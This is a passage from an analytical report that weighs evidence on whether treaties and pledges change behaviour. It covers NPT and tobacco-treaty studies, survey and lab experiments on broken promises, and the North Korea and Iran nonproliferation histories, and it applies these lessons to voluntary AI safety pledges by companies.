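Neither method fully solves the problem. Matching removes only the differences that researchers can measure, so matched countries may still have finance ministers with different intentions. Von Stein tries to account for such intentions, but has to assume a mathematical form for something nobody has observed. Both sides studied the same promise and reached nearly opposite conclusions, so a single estimate of a treaty's effect deserves little trust until studies using other methods have confirmed it.

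### The NPT and the pursuit of nuclear weapons

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu applied matching to the NPT in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). Danny Bressler explains and assesses their work in *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, an essay for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

Fuhrmann and Lupu's unit of analysis is the country-year, or one country in one year. They first estimated how likely each country was to have ratified the NPT, as a measure of its willingness to join. They then paired country-years that were very similar on this and other measures, except that one country belonged to the treaty and the other did not. For example, two countries might each have had an estimated 70% chance of being members in 1975, but only one had joined. Comparing them is fairer than comparing a keen member with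 a state that would never have considered joining. Fuhrmann and Lupu used the matched sample to estimate how membership affected the chance that a country was pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year.

That chance was 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members, so non-members were nearly six times as likely to pursue a bomb in a given year. If the yearly risk p stayed constant and each year were independent of the last, the chance of at least one year of pursuit in ten would be 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰, or about 50% for a non-member and 11% for a member.

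These ten-year figures are only an illustration. A weapons programme usually lasts for years, so a country that pursued the bomb this year will probably do so next year, and the same yearly average could come from fewer countries than the calculation implies. Risk also differs between countries. If half the non-members had a yearly risk of 13.3% and the rest had none, the average would still be 6.65% in the first year, but only about 38% of all non-members would pursue a bomb within ten years. A country's risk also changes when it gets a new leader or a rival arms itself.

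The larger doubt is whether the treaty caused the gap. A simple model assumes that membership has no effect, and that governments with a secret ambition to build the bomb pursue it in 20% of years while others never do. To produce Fuhrmann and Lupu's figures, about 33% of the non-members would need to have this ambition, but only about 6% of the members matched with them. A hidden difference would therefore have to be very large to explain the whole gap. Their own sensitivity tests agree with this. Bressler reports that only quite a large omitted influence could reverse the direction of the result. A smaller one could still shrink the effect considerably.

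Earlier studies were less favourable to the treaty. Fuhrmann and Lupu tabulated 13 of them. Six found that NPT membership went with less proliferation, and the other seven had mixed results or found no significant relationship. This tally doesn't settle whether the treaty reduces proliferation. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, so a study that finds no significant relationship may just have too little data to detect one. The evidence is also fragile because governments hide their programmes. Historians disagree about when some programmes began and ended, and moving a few dates or reclassifying a few countries can change a study's conclusion.

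Bressler asks whether better data could settle the matter. The ideal experiment would replay history without the NPT, and the next best would assign membership at random. But governments chose whether to join, and they had an incentive to disguise their reasons. Some never wanted the bomb. Others wanted it but joined because of pressure from allies or the promise of civilian nuclear technology, and then found it hard to pursue the bomb under inspection. Still others joined under one leader and regretted it under the next. All of them would have claimed never to have wanted the bomb, so we cannot tell from the membership list how many the treaty restrained. Bressler calls problems of this kind "fundamentally unidentified questions", a term borrowed from the econometricians Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke.

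Non-members are also an imperfect comparison because the NPT may have restrained them too, by making nuclear weapons less acceptable everywhere. Suppose the treaty cut the yearly risk of proliferation from 10% to 2% for members and from 10% to 6% for non-members. Comparing the two groups would show a reduction of 4 percentage points, even though the treaty had reduced members' risk by 8. The comparison also gets harder as more countries join a treaty. More than 190 have now joined the NPT, and the few that remain outside are unusual.

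Bressler still considers Fuhrmann and Lupu's study the most credible statistical answer available. In an earlier CSIS essay, *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, he argues that the treaty has probably restrained proliferation, since IAEA inspectors have exposed information that other governments could act on. This is a reason to expect an effect in the direction Fuhrmann and Lupu found. The size of the effect is much less certain, and some of it may be due to the governments that acted rather than to the treaty, since the NPT has no penalties of its own and states have had to impose them.

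### Why a successful threat can look weak

Sanctions are one such penalty, and Nicholas Miller argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that they work mainly by deterring countries from starting nuclear weapons programmes. In the late 1970s American legislation made it credible that a country seeking the bomb would lose US aid and trade. This deterred countries that depended heavily on the United States. Those that went ahead had little to lose, so sanctions could not do much to stop them, and these failures gave sanctions a misleadingly poor reputation.

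Suppose 20 governments are tempted to build a bomb. Fifteen depend on the United States and drop the idea when they learn they would face sanctions. The other five start programmes, the United States imposes sanctions on all five, and one gives up. The policy has stopped 16 of the 20 governments, 15 of them by threat alone, but a study that counted only imposed sanctions would show one success in five.

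Miller finds that the countries that have started nuclear weapons programmes since the late 1970s have depended little on the United States. An obvious alternative explanation is that the United States often protects the countries that depend on it, so they have less need for a bomb. The timing favours Miller's explanation, because some countries were already dependent and had weapons programmes before the threat of US sanctions became credible. However, NPT membership was spreading in the same period, and the two influences are difficult to separate.

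If Miller is right, the success rate of past penalties is a bad guide to whether penalties deter. The selection effect that makes a treaty's compliance record look better makes sanctions look less effective, because they are left with the hardest cases. But penalties would also rarely succeed if nobody believed the threat, and Bressler points out that we cannot observe the programmes that deterrence prevented. To tell the two situations apart, researchers need to test whether the actors with most to lose behave differently once a threat becomes credible, as Miller tried to do. Similarly, the absence of fines against AI companies would not show whether they feared a regulator or ignored it.

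### One treaty followed over time

When nearly every country has joined a treaty, researchers can compare the years before and after it instead of comparing members with non-members. Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues did this in *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* (2019). The 2003 treaty had 181 members by 2019. They collected figures on cigarette consumption from 1970 to 2015 for 71 countries that together account for over 95% of the world total.

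Consumption per adult had been falling since about 1985, so a further fall after 2003 would not by itself have shown that the treaty worked. The researchers used an interrupted time series, which extends the earlier trend beyond the event and checks for a break. In its simplest form the equation is

Y = a + b × (year) + c × (1 after the treaty, 0 before) + d × (years since the treaty).

Y is the yearly change in cigarettes smoked per adult, b is the trend before the treaty, c is a sudden change after it, and d is a lasting change in the trend. If the treaty sped up the decline, c or d should be negative. These letters are unrelated to those in the deterrence condition.

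For the world as a whole, both estimates were slightly positive, and neither differed significantly from zero. The researchers got much the same result when they used 1999, when negotiations began, or the year the treaty became binding on each country. They therefore found no sign that the treaty had accelerated the decline.

A second method used each country's economy, political system, tobacco industry and level of development to predict how much its people would have smoked without the treaty. By 2008 the average adult was smoking about 150 more cigarettes a year than predicted. But only a gap of more than 364 would have fallen outside the prediction's 95% range, so the method could have missed a cut of 300 cigarettes per adult.

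The global average also combined very different results. Ten years after the treaty, adults in high-income countries smoked over 1,000 fewer cigarettes a year than predicted, while those in low- and middle-income countries smoked over 500 more. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that rising incomes made cigarettes more affordable in poorer countries, and that tobacco companies may have moved their marketing there as richer countries tightened their rules. If the companies did so, the treaty may have shifted some of the harm instead of reducing it. They also note that the European Union required countries wanting to join to adopt strict tobacco controls. Those countries risked their chance of membership if they did not comply, whereas the tobacco treaty had no enforcement mechanism.

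Like any interrupted time series, the study assumes that the old trend would have continued without the treaty. Anything else that changed around 2003 could create a break or hide one. Even so, this is a stronger design than most in the field. A systematic review that Hoffman and colleagues cite had found only one other quasi-experiment on an international law, a study of how tax treaties affect foreign investment. (A quasi-experiment builds a comparison for what would have happened otherwise, but without assigning anyone at random.)

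### Applying these methods to AI norms

The tobacco researchers had 44 yearly changes to analyse and could count cigarettes, but anyone studying AI norms has far less data. If 12 of the 16 companies behind the Seoul pledge tested every model before release, compared with 8 of 16 similar companies that did not sign, the gap would be 25 percentage points. With so few companies, its 95% confidence interval would run from roughly −7 to +57 points, so the pledge could have had no effect. In practice, there are fewer than 16 similar companies to compare.

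A yearly series would also have too few observations, with only two or three after the Seoul pledge. Researchers could get more by studying model releases instead of years, recording, for example, how long before each release a company finished its safety tests. However, several releases by one company would provide less information than the same number by different companies. The models also became much more capable over the same period, so a company might have tested more because its models had become more dangerous, or less because competition had become fiercer, regardless of what it had promised.

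It is also unclear what to count. Published safety frameworks are easy to count, but a company can publish a weak one. The number of tests is a poor measure of their quality. Counting harmful incidents comes closer to what people care about, but a pledge to report incidents would raise the count even if it made AI safer. If reports rose from 5 to 20 a year, we would not know whether there were more accidents or whether companies were disclosing more of them. Researchers would need to agree on a measure before looking at the results, or each could choose the one that supported their view.

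Interviews can supply some of the missing evidence while a norm is new. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* asked informed people in four high-income countries what had changed after the adoption of a voluntary code on recruiting health workers from abroad. Most reported no significant change in policy or regulation as a direct result of the code, both eleven months and four years after its adoption. Someone who took part in a company's release decision may similarly know whether anyone mentioned the pledge, which a comparison of sixteen companies could not show. But informants can misjudge the reasons for a decision, and companies have an interest in crediting their own pledges.

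For now, the best statistical evidence for judging AI pledges comes from treaties between states. It gives little reason to expect much from promises that rely on transparency alone, and some reason to think that penalties would help. However, companies might respond more strongly to publicity than governments do, because they can lose customers and staff.

Governments could make later studies easier by planning for them. If a public institute had the staff to inspect only half of all new models, it could choose which ones at random, announce the choice early in development, and compare how thoroughly companies tested the models in each group. This would avoid the selection effect, because no company could volunteer for inspection or refuse it.

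## Experiments on what a broken promise costs

Researchers can't randomly assign countries to sign treaties, but they can use survey experiments to test how people react to a broken commitment. In a typical experiment, everyone reads about the same policy, but only a randomly chosen group learns that it breaks an international commitment. Random assignment should make the two groups otherwise alike on average, even in ways that nobody has measured. If 45% of the people told about the breach approve of the policy, compared with 60% of the others, then learning of the breach lowers approval by about 15 points. This loss of approval at home is one part of C, the penalty in the deterrence condition, and no treaty body has to impose it.

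### How much a voluntary pledge changes opinion

The 2015 Paris climate agreement resembles many AI pledges because each country sets its own target and faces no formal penalty for missing it. In late 2018 the political scientists Tingley and Tomz surveyed 2,230 American adults for *International commitments and domestic opinion* (2019). Some read a hypothetical scenario in which the United States had joined the agreement in 2021 and pledged to cut carbon emissions by 25%, while the others read that it had refused to join. Everyone then chose between pairs of policies drawn from three options: a 25% cut costing the average household $32 a month, a 10% cut costing $10, and no action.

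| Choice | Support without a pledge | Support after a 25% pledge |
|---|---|---|
| 25% cut over no action | 64% | 78% |
| 25% cut over 10% cut | 36% | 65% |
| 10% cut over no action | 74% | 75% |

Support for doing nothing fell by 14 points when it meant breaking a promise, with a margin of error of about 4 points. When the alternative was a 25% cut, the pledge reduced support for a 10% cut by 29 points. The pledge made no real difference to the choice between a 10% cut and no action, since both would have broken it.

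In another survey of 1,574 people, Tingley and Tomz varied the monthly price of the 25% cut. At every price, the pledge made people more likely to prefer that cut to the 10% cut, but it turned a minority into a majority only at $32 and $64. At $128, support rose from 19% to 45%, so most people still preferred to break the promise.

The size of the pledge also mattered. Among 1,248 further respondents, some read that the government had pledged a cut of only 10%. Of these, 28% supported the 25% cut over the 10% cut, compared with 36% when there was no pledge, apparently because the smaller cut now kept a promise. A 30% pledge, which neither policy would have met, produced less support for the 25% cut than a 25% pledge did. An AI pledge that only repeats what companies already do might similarly weaken public support for stricter rules.

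Before the main experiment, the researchers told some respondents that the agreement had no legal or economic penalties. This had no effect on their answers, which is encouraging for soft law. However, the other respondents may have already assumed there were no such penalties, or people may have expected a breach to have bad consequences anyway.

### Who points out the breach

Respondents learned from the survey which policies would violate the pledge. Voters rarely get such clear information, and a government that has broken a promise usually won't volunteer it. Other countries can provide it by publicly condemning the violator, a practice called naming and shaming.

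In *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, Tingley and Tomz ran an experiment with 2,884 American adults. Everyone read that the United States had pledged to cut its emissions by 25%. The researchers varied what the government did next, and whether many countries said it should be ashamed. Without this criticism, 17% approved when the government did nothing, 64% when it cut emissions by 5%, and 73% when it made the full cut. Making a fifth of the promised cut therefore gained the government 47 of the 56 percentage points of approval that full compliance would have brought.

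Foreign criticism lowered approval of the 5% cut, which only partly kept the promise, from 64% to 42%. It made little difference when the government had done nothing or had fully kept its promise. If other countries criticised only breaches, moving from partial to full compliance would raise approval by about 30 points, compared with 9 if there were no criticism. Tingley and Tomz had expected this pattern, reasoning that people who already deplore inaction learn little from hearing it condemned, while people with mixed feelings about a half-kept promise are easier to sway.

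The critics also told respondents that the United States had violated its promises. People who read no criticism had to work this out by comparing 5% with 25%. The 22-point drop may therefore come partly from learning about the breach and partly from hearing it condemned. If so, an outside group might achieve some of the effect for AI pledges just by publishing a list of missed tests, without any government denouncing a company.

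Violators can also limit the loss of approval by responding to criticism. When the government apologised and promised to do more, the drop in approval shrank from 22 points to 8. Telling other countries not to meddle reduced it only to 16. Tingley and Tomz do not know how long the public would accept an apology if no action followed. In a later survey, criticism from allies was not significantly more effective than criticism from other countries.

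In an experiment on a hypothetical ban on explosive weapons, praise from other countries raised public support for joining, but shaming did not. Companies may be vulnerable to criticism in much the same way as governments. Research that Tingley and Tomz cite suggests that firms earn goodwill with partial environmental measures and that campaigners' criticism can take some of it away. An AI company that publishes a safety framework but runs only some of the promised tests is in a similar position.

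### Torture, drones and nuclear weapons

A climate pledge costs households money, but a country may lose lives or a war because of a promise about security. Experiments on security promises have had more mixed results.

Research including an experiment by Wallace (2013), *International Law and Public Attitudes Toward Torture*, has found that international law lowers American civilians' support for torture. In two national surveys, general appeals to the law had little effect on military veterans, but their support for torture fell when the rules were very precise or when a third party could punish violations. This suggests that people with experience of the work a rule governs may care more about its details than the public does.

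Drone strikes are a harder case for the law, because American politicians of both parties supported them and polls consistently showed public approval. Sarah Kreps and Geoffrey Wallace surveyed about 2,000 American adults in September 2013 (OpenGlobalRights, *International law and US public support for drone strikes*). Some respondents read criticism from international organisations or campaign groups that the strikes either broke international law or created more terrorists than they killed. In *International law, military effectiveness, and public support for drone strikes* (2016), Kreps and Wallace report that such criticism can change opinion even on an important security policy. Peace Science Digest's *International Influence on U.S. Public Support for Drone Strikes* adds that legal criticism from international organisations influenced people more than the government's claims that the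 strikes were legal and effective.

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and some scholars attribute this to an unwritten taboo that makes their use almost unthinkable. *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) tested this idea on the American public and found only a weak aversion. Support for a nuclear strike depended largely on its military usefulness, and rose sharply when nuclear weapons had a better chance than conventional ones of destroying an important target. Those who opposed a strike seemed to do so mainly because it might encourage other states to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies, which is closer to the reasoning in a repeated prisoner's dilemma than to a taboo.

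Later experiments in the United States and India, which their author describes in Lawfare, found that 37% to 54% of respondents supported nuclear use even by a foreign country. Support was no lower when an ally or partner carried out the attack than when the respondent's own government did. A state that broke the norm might therefore face less condemnation from friendly publics than a nuclear taboo would imply. But none of the targets in these scenarios had nuclear weapons, so respondents did not have to consider nuclear retaliation by the target.

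Individual responses also differ widely from these averages. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports on online experiments that began in 2019. They used a scenario, originally by Sagan and Valentino, in which the United States is at war with Iran and faces a dilemma like President Truman's in 1945. The answers depended on context, how people reasoned and their personal traits. The researchers conclude that we should not assume leaders will act predictably or avoid nuclear weapons in a deep crisis.

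The review essay *Nuclear Shibboleths* accepts that this literature has produced an impressive, if contested, body of evidence, but criticizes its underlying theory. The surveys might understate a norm's strength because they present nuclear use as an option, while in government a norm may discourage officials from even proposing it. A survey that asks whether a company should release an untested model could miss the influence of a testing norm in the same way.

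### Games with real money

Survey respondents lose nothing by approving of a costly promise. Laboratory games can correct for this by paying players more if they let the others down.

In a well-known example, *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (2000), the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter put people in groups of four and gave each person 20 tokens a round. Each token contributed to a common project paid 0.4 tokens to every member of the group, so the contributor lost 0.6 tokens overall. If all four contributed everything, each ended with 32 tokens. If one kept everything while the others contributed everything, that player ended with 44 and the others with 24.

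When players could not punish each other, contributions fell towards zero over ten rounds. When they could pay to reduce another player's earnings, many did so to punish free riders. Contributions then rose, and came close to the maximum in groups that stayed together.

This is good evidence that people will pay to enforce a norm of cooperation, but the game made enforcement easy. Everyone could see exactly what the others had contributed, so no one could hide a low contribution. The players were also roughly equal, whereas a government deciding whether to punish a breach may depend on the violator for trade or military protection.

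Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg studied a different difficulty, uncertainty about the threshold for catastrophe, in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). Players in groups of ten had to contribute enough together to avoid a catastrophe that would cost them all money. Most groups reached the threshold when they knew what it was, but when they knew only the range in which it lay, contributions fell far short and catastrophe became almost inevitable.

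A simplified version shows why. Suppose ten players each lose 20 if the group contributes fewer than 100 units, and each unit costs its contributor 1. If everyone else has paid their share of 10, the last player will pay 10 to avoid losing 20. Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 50 to 150. Within that range, each extra unit lowers the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth 2 to the group but only 0.2 to the player who pays 1 for it. Each player therefore prefers to contribute nothing.

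In this example, halving the range to 50 units would still leave each unit worth only 0.4 to the player who contributes it. A player would have a reason to contribute only if the range were narrower than 20 units. Nobody knows how capable an AI model must be before its release could cause a catastrophe, so safety research might have to reduce that uncertainty a great deal before it changed anyone's incentives.

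Barrett and Dannenberg later tested whether having players review each other's pledges would help. In *An Experimental Investigation into "Pledge and Review" in Climate Negotiations* (2016), review raised the players' targets and pledges more than it raised their contributions. This suggests that ambitious pledges are not good evidence that a review process works.

### From survey answers to decisions about AI

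Tingley and Tomz found the 22-point drop in a survey that asked about a policy. They note that the effect on a politician's approval might be smaller, because voters judge politicians on many other things. They also told respondents about the foreign criticism, which people who don't follow the news might never hear about. Their figures are best read as what could happen if the public were paying attention.

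Another objection is that the scenarios are invented. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) criticise nuclear experiments for leaving out real political stakes and context, and built theirs around Donald Trump's statements on nuclear weapons before the 2016 election. Tingley and Tomz reply to this kind of concern by citing research in which people responded much the same way to hypothetical and real scenarios. That research gives some reason to trust the answers people give, but it doesn't show that they would change their vote.

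Domestic disapproval also deters only leaders who need approval. The experiments on climate pledges, torture and drones all surveyed Americans, and Tingley and Tomz leave open whether shaming would work on an autocracy such as China. Chinese leaders may still care about public anger, but they don't face competitive elections, so the same drop in approval would probably harm them less. An agreement between the United States and China that relied on public opinion might therefore restrain the United States more than China.

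Evidence from people closer to the decisions is scarce. UC San Diego's *Naming and Shaming Can Be Effective to Get Countries to Act* describes a survey of more than 800 diplomats and scientific experts registered for UN climate conferences. Of these, 77% supported using the Paris Agreement's reporting system to compare countries' efforts. But this was an opinion survey, not an experiment, and people who have spent years in climate diplomacy may overrate its tools.

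No experiment appears to have measured what a government or company would lose by breaking an AI agreement, or whether public support for AI restraint depends on a rival's compliance. On the second question, the climate studies that Tingley and Tomz cite conflict. Some find more support for climate action when other countries act too, while others find strong support for doing something regardless. A pledge might lead people to support restraint whatever others do, or they might feel released from it once a rival cheats. Support could depend more on rivals' behavior for AI than for climate, because a rival that kept developing a dangerous system might gain a lasting military advantage.

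An experiment could test whether a rival's cheating makes breaking a promise less unpopular. Researchers would randomly vary whether the respondent's government had promised to delay a powerful model and whether the rival had kept the same promise, then ask respondents whether they approved of releasing the model early. If breaking the promise lowered approval by 20 points when the rival had kept its promise, but by 10 when the rival had cheated, researchers would need about 3,100 respondents to have a good chance of detecting the difference. They could recruit that many members of the public, but are unlikely to find that many senior officials or AI executives. Even a simple comparison between two groups of 50 officials would have a margin of error of about 20 points either way.

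## Nuclear non-proliferation: what happened to states that broke or refused the rules

The history of nuclear non-proliferation can show what governments do when they discover a real violation, which a survey can't. Several members of the NPT have secretly worked towards a bomb, and three states with nuclear weapons never joined. For each state, we can ask which rule applied, what the state did, who found out and how late, what penalty followed, and whether the state kept its next commitment.

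### From an inspector's finding to a penalty

IAEA inspectors compare the nuclear material a state has declared with what they measure on site. If the figures don't match, or the state refuses access, the IAEA's Director General tells the 35-country Board of Governors. The Board can then find the state in non-compliance and report it to the UN Security Council. It can also stop the IAEA's technical aid to the state, but it cannot impose sanctions.

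The IAEA does most of the detection, but the Security Council decides on the response and can impose sanctions that bind every UN member. A resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) can veto it. Individual governments then have to carry out the sanctions at their own ports, banks and borders.

A Security Council veto matters most when a measure will lapse unless members vote to renew it. A veto can block new sanctions or end a monitoring body whose mandate needs regular renewal, but it cannot remove sanctions that have no end date, because lifting them would also take a resolution.

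| State | Rule | What it did | Who found out, and how late | Penalty | Next commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | NPT member from 1985 | Produced undeclared plutonium, then enriched uranium and built weapons | IAEA in 1992, within about three years; US intelligence on enrichment in 2002, after several years | None in 1993; UN sanctions from 2006 | Kept a plutonium freeze for eight years while secretly pursuing enrichment; later deals collapsed |
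| Iran | NPT member from 1970 | Hid enrichment work and nuclear material | Exile group and IAEA in 2002–03, after about 18 years | UN sanctions from 2006, US and EU sanctions, military strikes from 2025 | Kept the 2015 deal until a year after the US left it |
| Iraq | NPT member from 1969 | Secretly tried to enrich uranium and design a bomb | Inspectors after the 1991 war, after about nine years | Forced disarmament, sanctions until 2003, invasion | Disarmed, but obstructed inspectors |
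| Libya | NPT member from 1975 | Bought enrichment equipment and a bomb design | US and British intelligence, after several years | Long-standing sanctions, mainly over terrorism | Disarmed from 2003 |
| Taiwan | NPT member from 1970 | Worked towards producing plutonium | US intelligence and IAEA in the 1970s; an informer by 1988 | US threats to its nuclear supplies and support | Broke a 1976 promise; complied after 1988 |
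| South Korea | Signed the NPT in 1968, ratified in 1975 | Planned a bomb; later ran small undeclared experiments | US intelligence within a few years; its own report in 2004, after up to 22 years | US threats to loans and the alliance; none in 2004 | Gave up the bomb, but hid the experiments |
| India | Never joined | Tested in 1974 and 1998 | The 1974 test revealed it | Loss of nuclear trade, US sanctions in 1998 | No test since 1998 |
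| Pakistan | Never joined | Built a bomb with stolen enrichment designs | US intelligence in the late 1970s, within a few years | US aid cuts in 1979 and 1990, sanctions in 1998 | No test since 1998 |
| Israel | Never joined | Built an undeclared arsenal | US intelligence by 1960, about two years after work began | Almost none | Has never declared its weapons |

### North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985 at the urging of the Soviet Union, which had offered to build it nuclear power reactors. The treaty allowed 18 months to conclude a safeguards agreement, but North Korea took more than six years, so inspectors began work only in 1992.

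North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium once, in 1990. The IAEA's analysis of samples suggested that it had done so several times, so the true amount was probably larger. American satellite photographs also showed two sites that seemed to hold waste from this work. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection of both. North Korea refused, and in March it gave notice that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

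Inspectors found the discrepancy in North Korea's nuclear declaration in less than a year, but the UN Security Council was slow to punish it. The IAEA Board reported North Korea to the Council in April 1993. In May the Council, with China abstaining, only called on North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea suspended the withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect. The next spring, it unloaded the fuel from its Yongbyon reactor in a way that destroyed much of the evidence of past production. The United States was preparing sanctions and considering an air strike when former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang and negotiated the outline of a deal.

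Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium programme, and the IAEA monitored the freeze. In return, an American-led consortium was to build two power reactors less suited to making bomb material, with a target date of 2003, and the United States was to arrange 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year until the first reactor was ready. The negotiators postponed the dispute over North Korea's past plutonium production, which it had to resolve with the inspectors before the reactors' key parts arrived.

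The plutonium freeze held for eight years, but in the late 1990s North Korea began to acquire enrichment technology from Pakistan, which offered a second route to a bomb. Meanwhile, the consortium often delivered oil late and did not pour the first concrete for the reactors until August 2002. That October American officials confronted North Korea about enrichment, and the consortium soon stopped the oil. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, restarted its reactor and, in January 2003, announced that it was leaving the NPT.

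North Korea's secret uranium enrichment was a more serious breach of the 1994 Agreed Framework than the late American oil deliveries. But the American response also ended the plutonium freeze, which North Korea had been observing, and the plutonium held under that freeze probably supplied its first bombs.

Whether North Korea legally left the NPT is disputed. Article X lets a member withdraw if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, but it must give three months' notice, with reasons, to the other members and the Security Council. When North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, it argued that it could leave the next day because it had served all but one day of its notice in 1993 before suspending it. Critics reply that a suspended notice can't resume ten years later, and that North Korea did not properly notify the other members. Some add that a state in breach of the treaty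 should not be able to escape the consequences by withdrawing.

In 2006 the Security Council demanded that North Korea retract its announcement that it was withdrawing from the NPT, but the treaty's members have never ruled on whether the withdrawal was valid. At some of their meetings the chair has kept North Korea's nameplate instead of placing it on a table or declaring the seat vacant. *The NPT & the sources of nuclear restraint* (Potter, 2010) counts the country as outside the treaty, as most analysts do. Even on the strict reading of the notice period, a full three months seem to have passed by April 2003. The dispute matters less in practice than it may seem, because leaving would not erase earlier breaches, and the Council's later orders to disarm bind North Korea whether it is a member or not.

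The Board reported North Korea to the Council again in February 2003, and the Council again imposed no sanctions. In September 2005, in talks with the United States, China, Russia, Japan and South Korea, North Korea promised to abandon all its nuclear weapons and programmes. In the same month the US Treasury acted against a bank in Macau, and Macau's authorities then froze about $25 million of North Korean money. North Korea stayed away from further talks, and on 9 October 2006 it tested a bomb. Five days later, more than thirteen years after the first referral, the Council unanimously adopted its first sanctions on North Korea, which banned trade in major weapons, goods for nuclear and missile programmes, and luxuries.

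Later deals did not last as long. In 2007 North Korea agreed to shut down Yongbyon in return for fuel and other concessions, and in 2008 it blew up the reactor's cooling tower. The parties then quarrelled over verification, and in 2009 North Korea expelled the inspectors and tested again. In February 2012 it promised to pause tests in an understanding that included American food aid, but it launched a rocket in April. After North Korea carried out two tests in 2016 and its largest in 2017, the Security Council banned most of its important exports and capped its oil imports. Donald Trump and Kim Jong Un met in 2018 and 2019, but could not agree on how much North Korea should dismantle and how much sanctions relief it should get in return.

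Those sanctions are still in force, but the UN expert panel that monitored them closed in April 2024, after Russia vetoed the renewal of its mandate in March. Eleven governments, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, have since set up a replacement outside the UN, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT).

The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's (MSMT) *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (September 2026) covers North Koreans working abroad, whom every country had to send home by 2019. The British foreign ministry (FCDO) published a summary in *Joint Statement of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) on the Report*. The team estimates that between 35,600 and 101,280 workers are still abroad, nearly all in China and Russia, and that they earned $450 million to $800 million for North Korea's weapons programmes in 2025.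 The ranges are wide because it is hard to count workers without access to the countries that employ them. The report draws on open sources and information from the participating governments, which include neither China nor Russia. The team gave 35 countries advance notice of its findings and a chance to reply, but it can only urge them to act.

In October 2026 a North Korean spokesperson said that sanctions would not affect the country's position as a nuclear weapons state, according to Yonhap's *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026). A government would say this whether or not sanctions were hurting it. But twenty years of sanctions have not made North Korea disarm, although they may have slowed its programmes.

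### Iran

In August 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed an enrichment plant under construction at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. Iran's safeguards terms did not yet require it to declare either plant. But when inspectors followed up in 2003, they found clear breaches. Iran had imported uranium and tested enrichment machines without telling them. The enrichment programme dated back to 1985. The IAEA later concluded that Iran had also run a coordinated effort to develop a nuclear explosive until 2003.

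Iran paused enrichment while it negotiated with Britain, France and Germany, then resumed. The IAEA Board found it in non-compliance in 2005 and reported it to the UN Security Council in February 2006. When Iran ignored the Council's order to stop enrichment, the Council imposed sanctions that December and tightened them until 2010. Russia and China voted for the sanctions each time. American and European measures against Iran's oil and banks hurt more, and by 2013 its oil exports had fallen by roughly half.

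In return for relief from sanctions under the nuclear deal of July 2015, Iran cut its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from about 19,000 to about 6,000. It also agreed to hold no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium for 15 years, at a purity of no more than 3.67%. A bomb usually needs about 90%. The United States estimated that these limits would lengthen the time Iran needed to produce enough material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. Inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits, except that it slightly exceeded its heavy water limit twice in 2016 and corrected this both times.

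The United States nevertheless left the deal in May 2018. The Trump administration objected that the main limits would expire and that the deal did not cover missiles or Iran's allied militias. Neither objection was evidence that Iran had broken the deal. Iran stayed within the limits for another year while European governments tried, with little success, to protect its trade from American sanctions. It then broke the limits in steps and began enriching uranium to 60% purity in April 2021. It also failed to explain uranium traces that inspectors had found at undeclared sites, a separate breach of its basic safeguards obligations.

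Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026) reproduces an IAEA report that covers events from June 2025 onward. On 12 June the IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance over the undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July. The two sides agreed on inspection procedures in Cairo in September, but Iran cancelled that agreement in November after another Board resolution.

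**Snapback sanctions on Iran**

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran contained an unusual "snapback" clause to keep a veto from protecting Iran. If a party complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended, and any permanent member could veto that vote. The United States tried to use the clause in 2020, but most Council members said it had given up the right by leaving the deal. Britain, France and Germany used it in August 2025, and the sanctions returned on 27 September. They freeze Iranian assets abroad, halt arms deals and penalise missile development (Siasat, *Russia, China veto UN bid to monitor Iran sanctions*, 2026).

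Russia and China hold that the move was invalid and that the sanctions ended in October 2025. The committee overseeing the sanctions did not meet in the following year, according to Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* (2026). The two countries rejected all eight experts proposed for its monitoring panel. On 17 September 2026 they vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate, which eleven members supported, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026). Under snapback, no country could veto the return of sanctions, but enforcing them still depended on governments that did not want to do so. An AI agreement with automatic penalties could fail in the same way if the countries that had to apply them disputed the trigger.

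The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and a ceasefire followed in April. In June, the United States and Iran agreed on a memorandum that required Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium and waived American sanctions without permanently lifting them, according to Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026). The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026) reports that the agreement soon collapsed over the Strait of Hormuz. In early December, the two governments were not negotiating, according to an American official quoted by Axios and relayed in Lebanon24's *رغم جهود الوسطاء... لا محادثات جدية مع إيران*.

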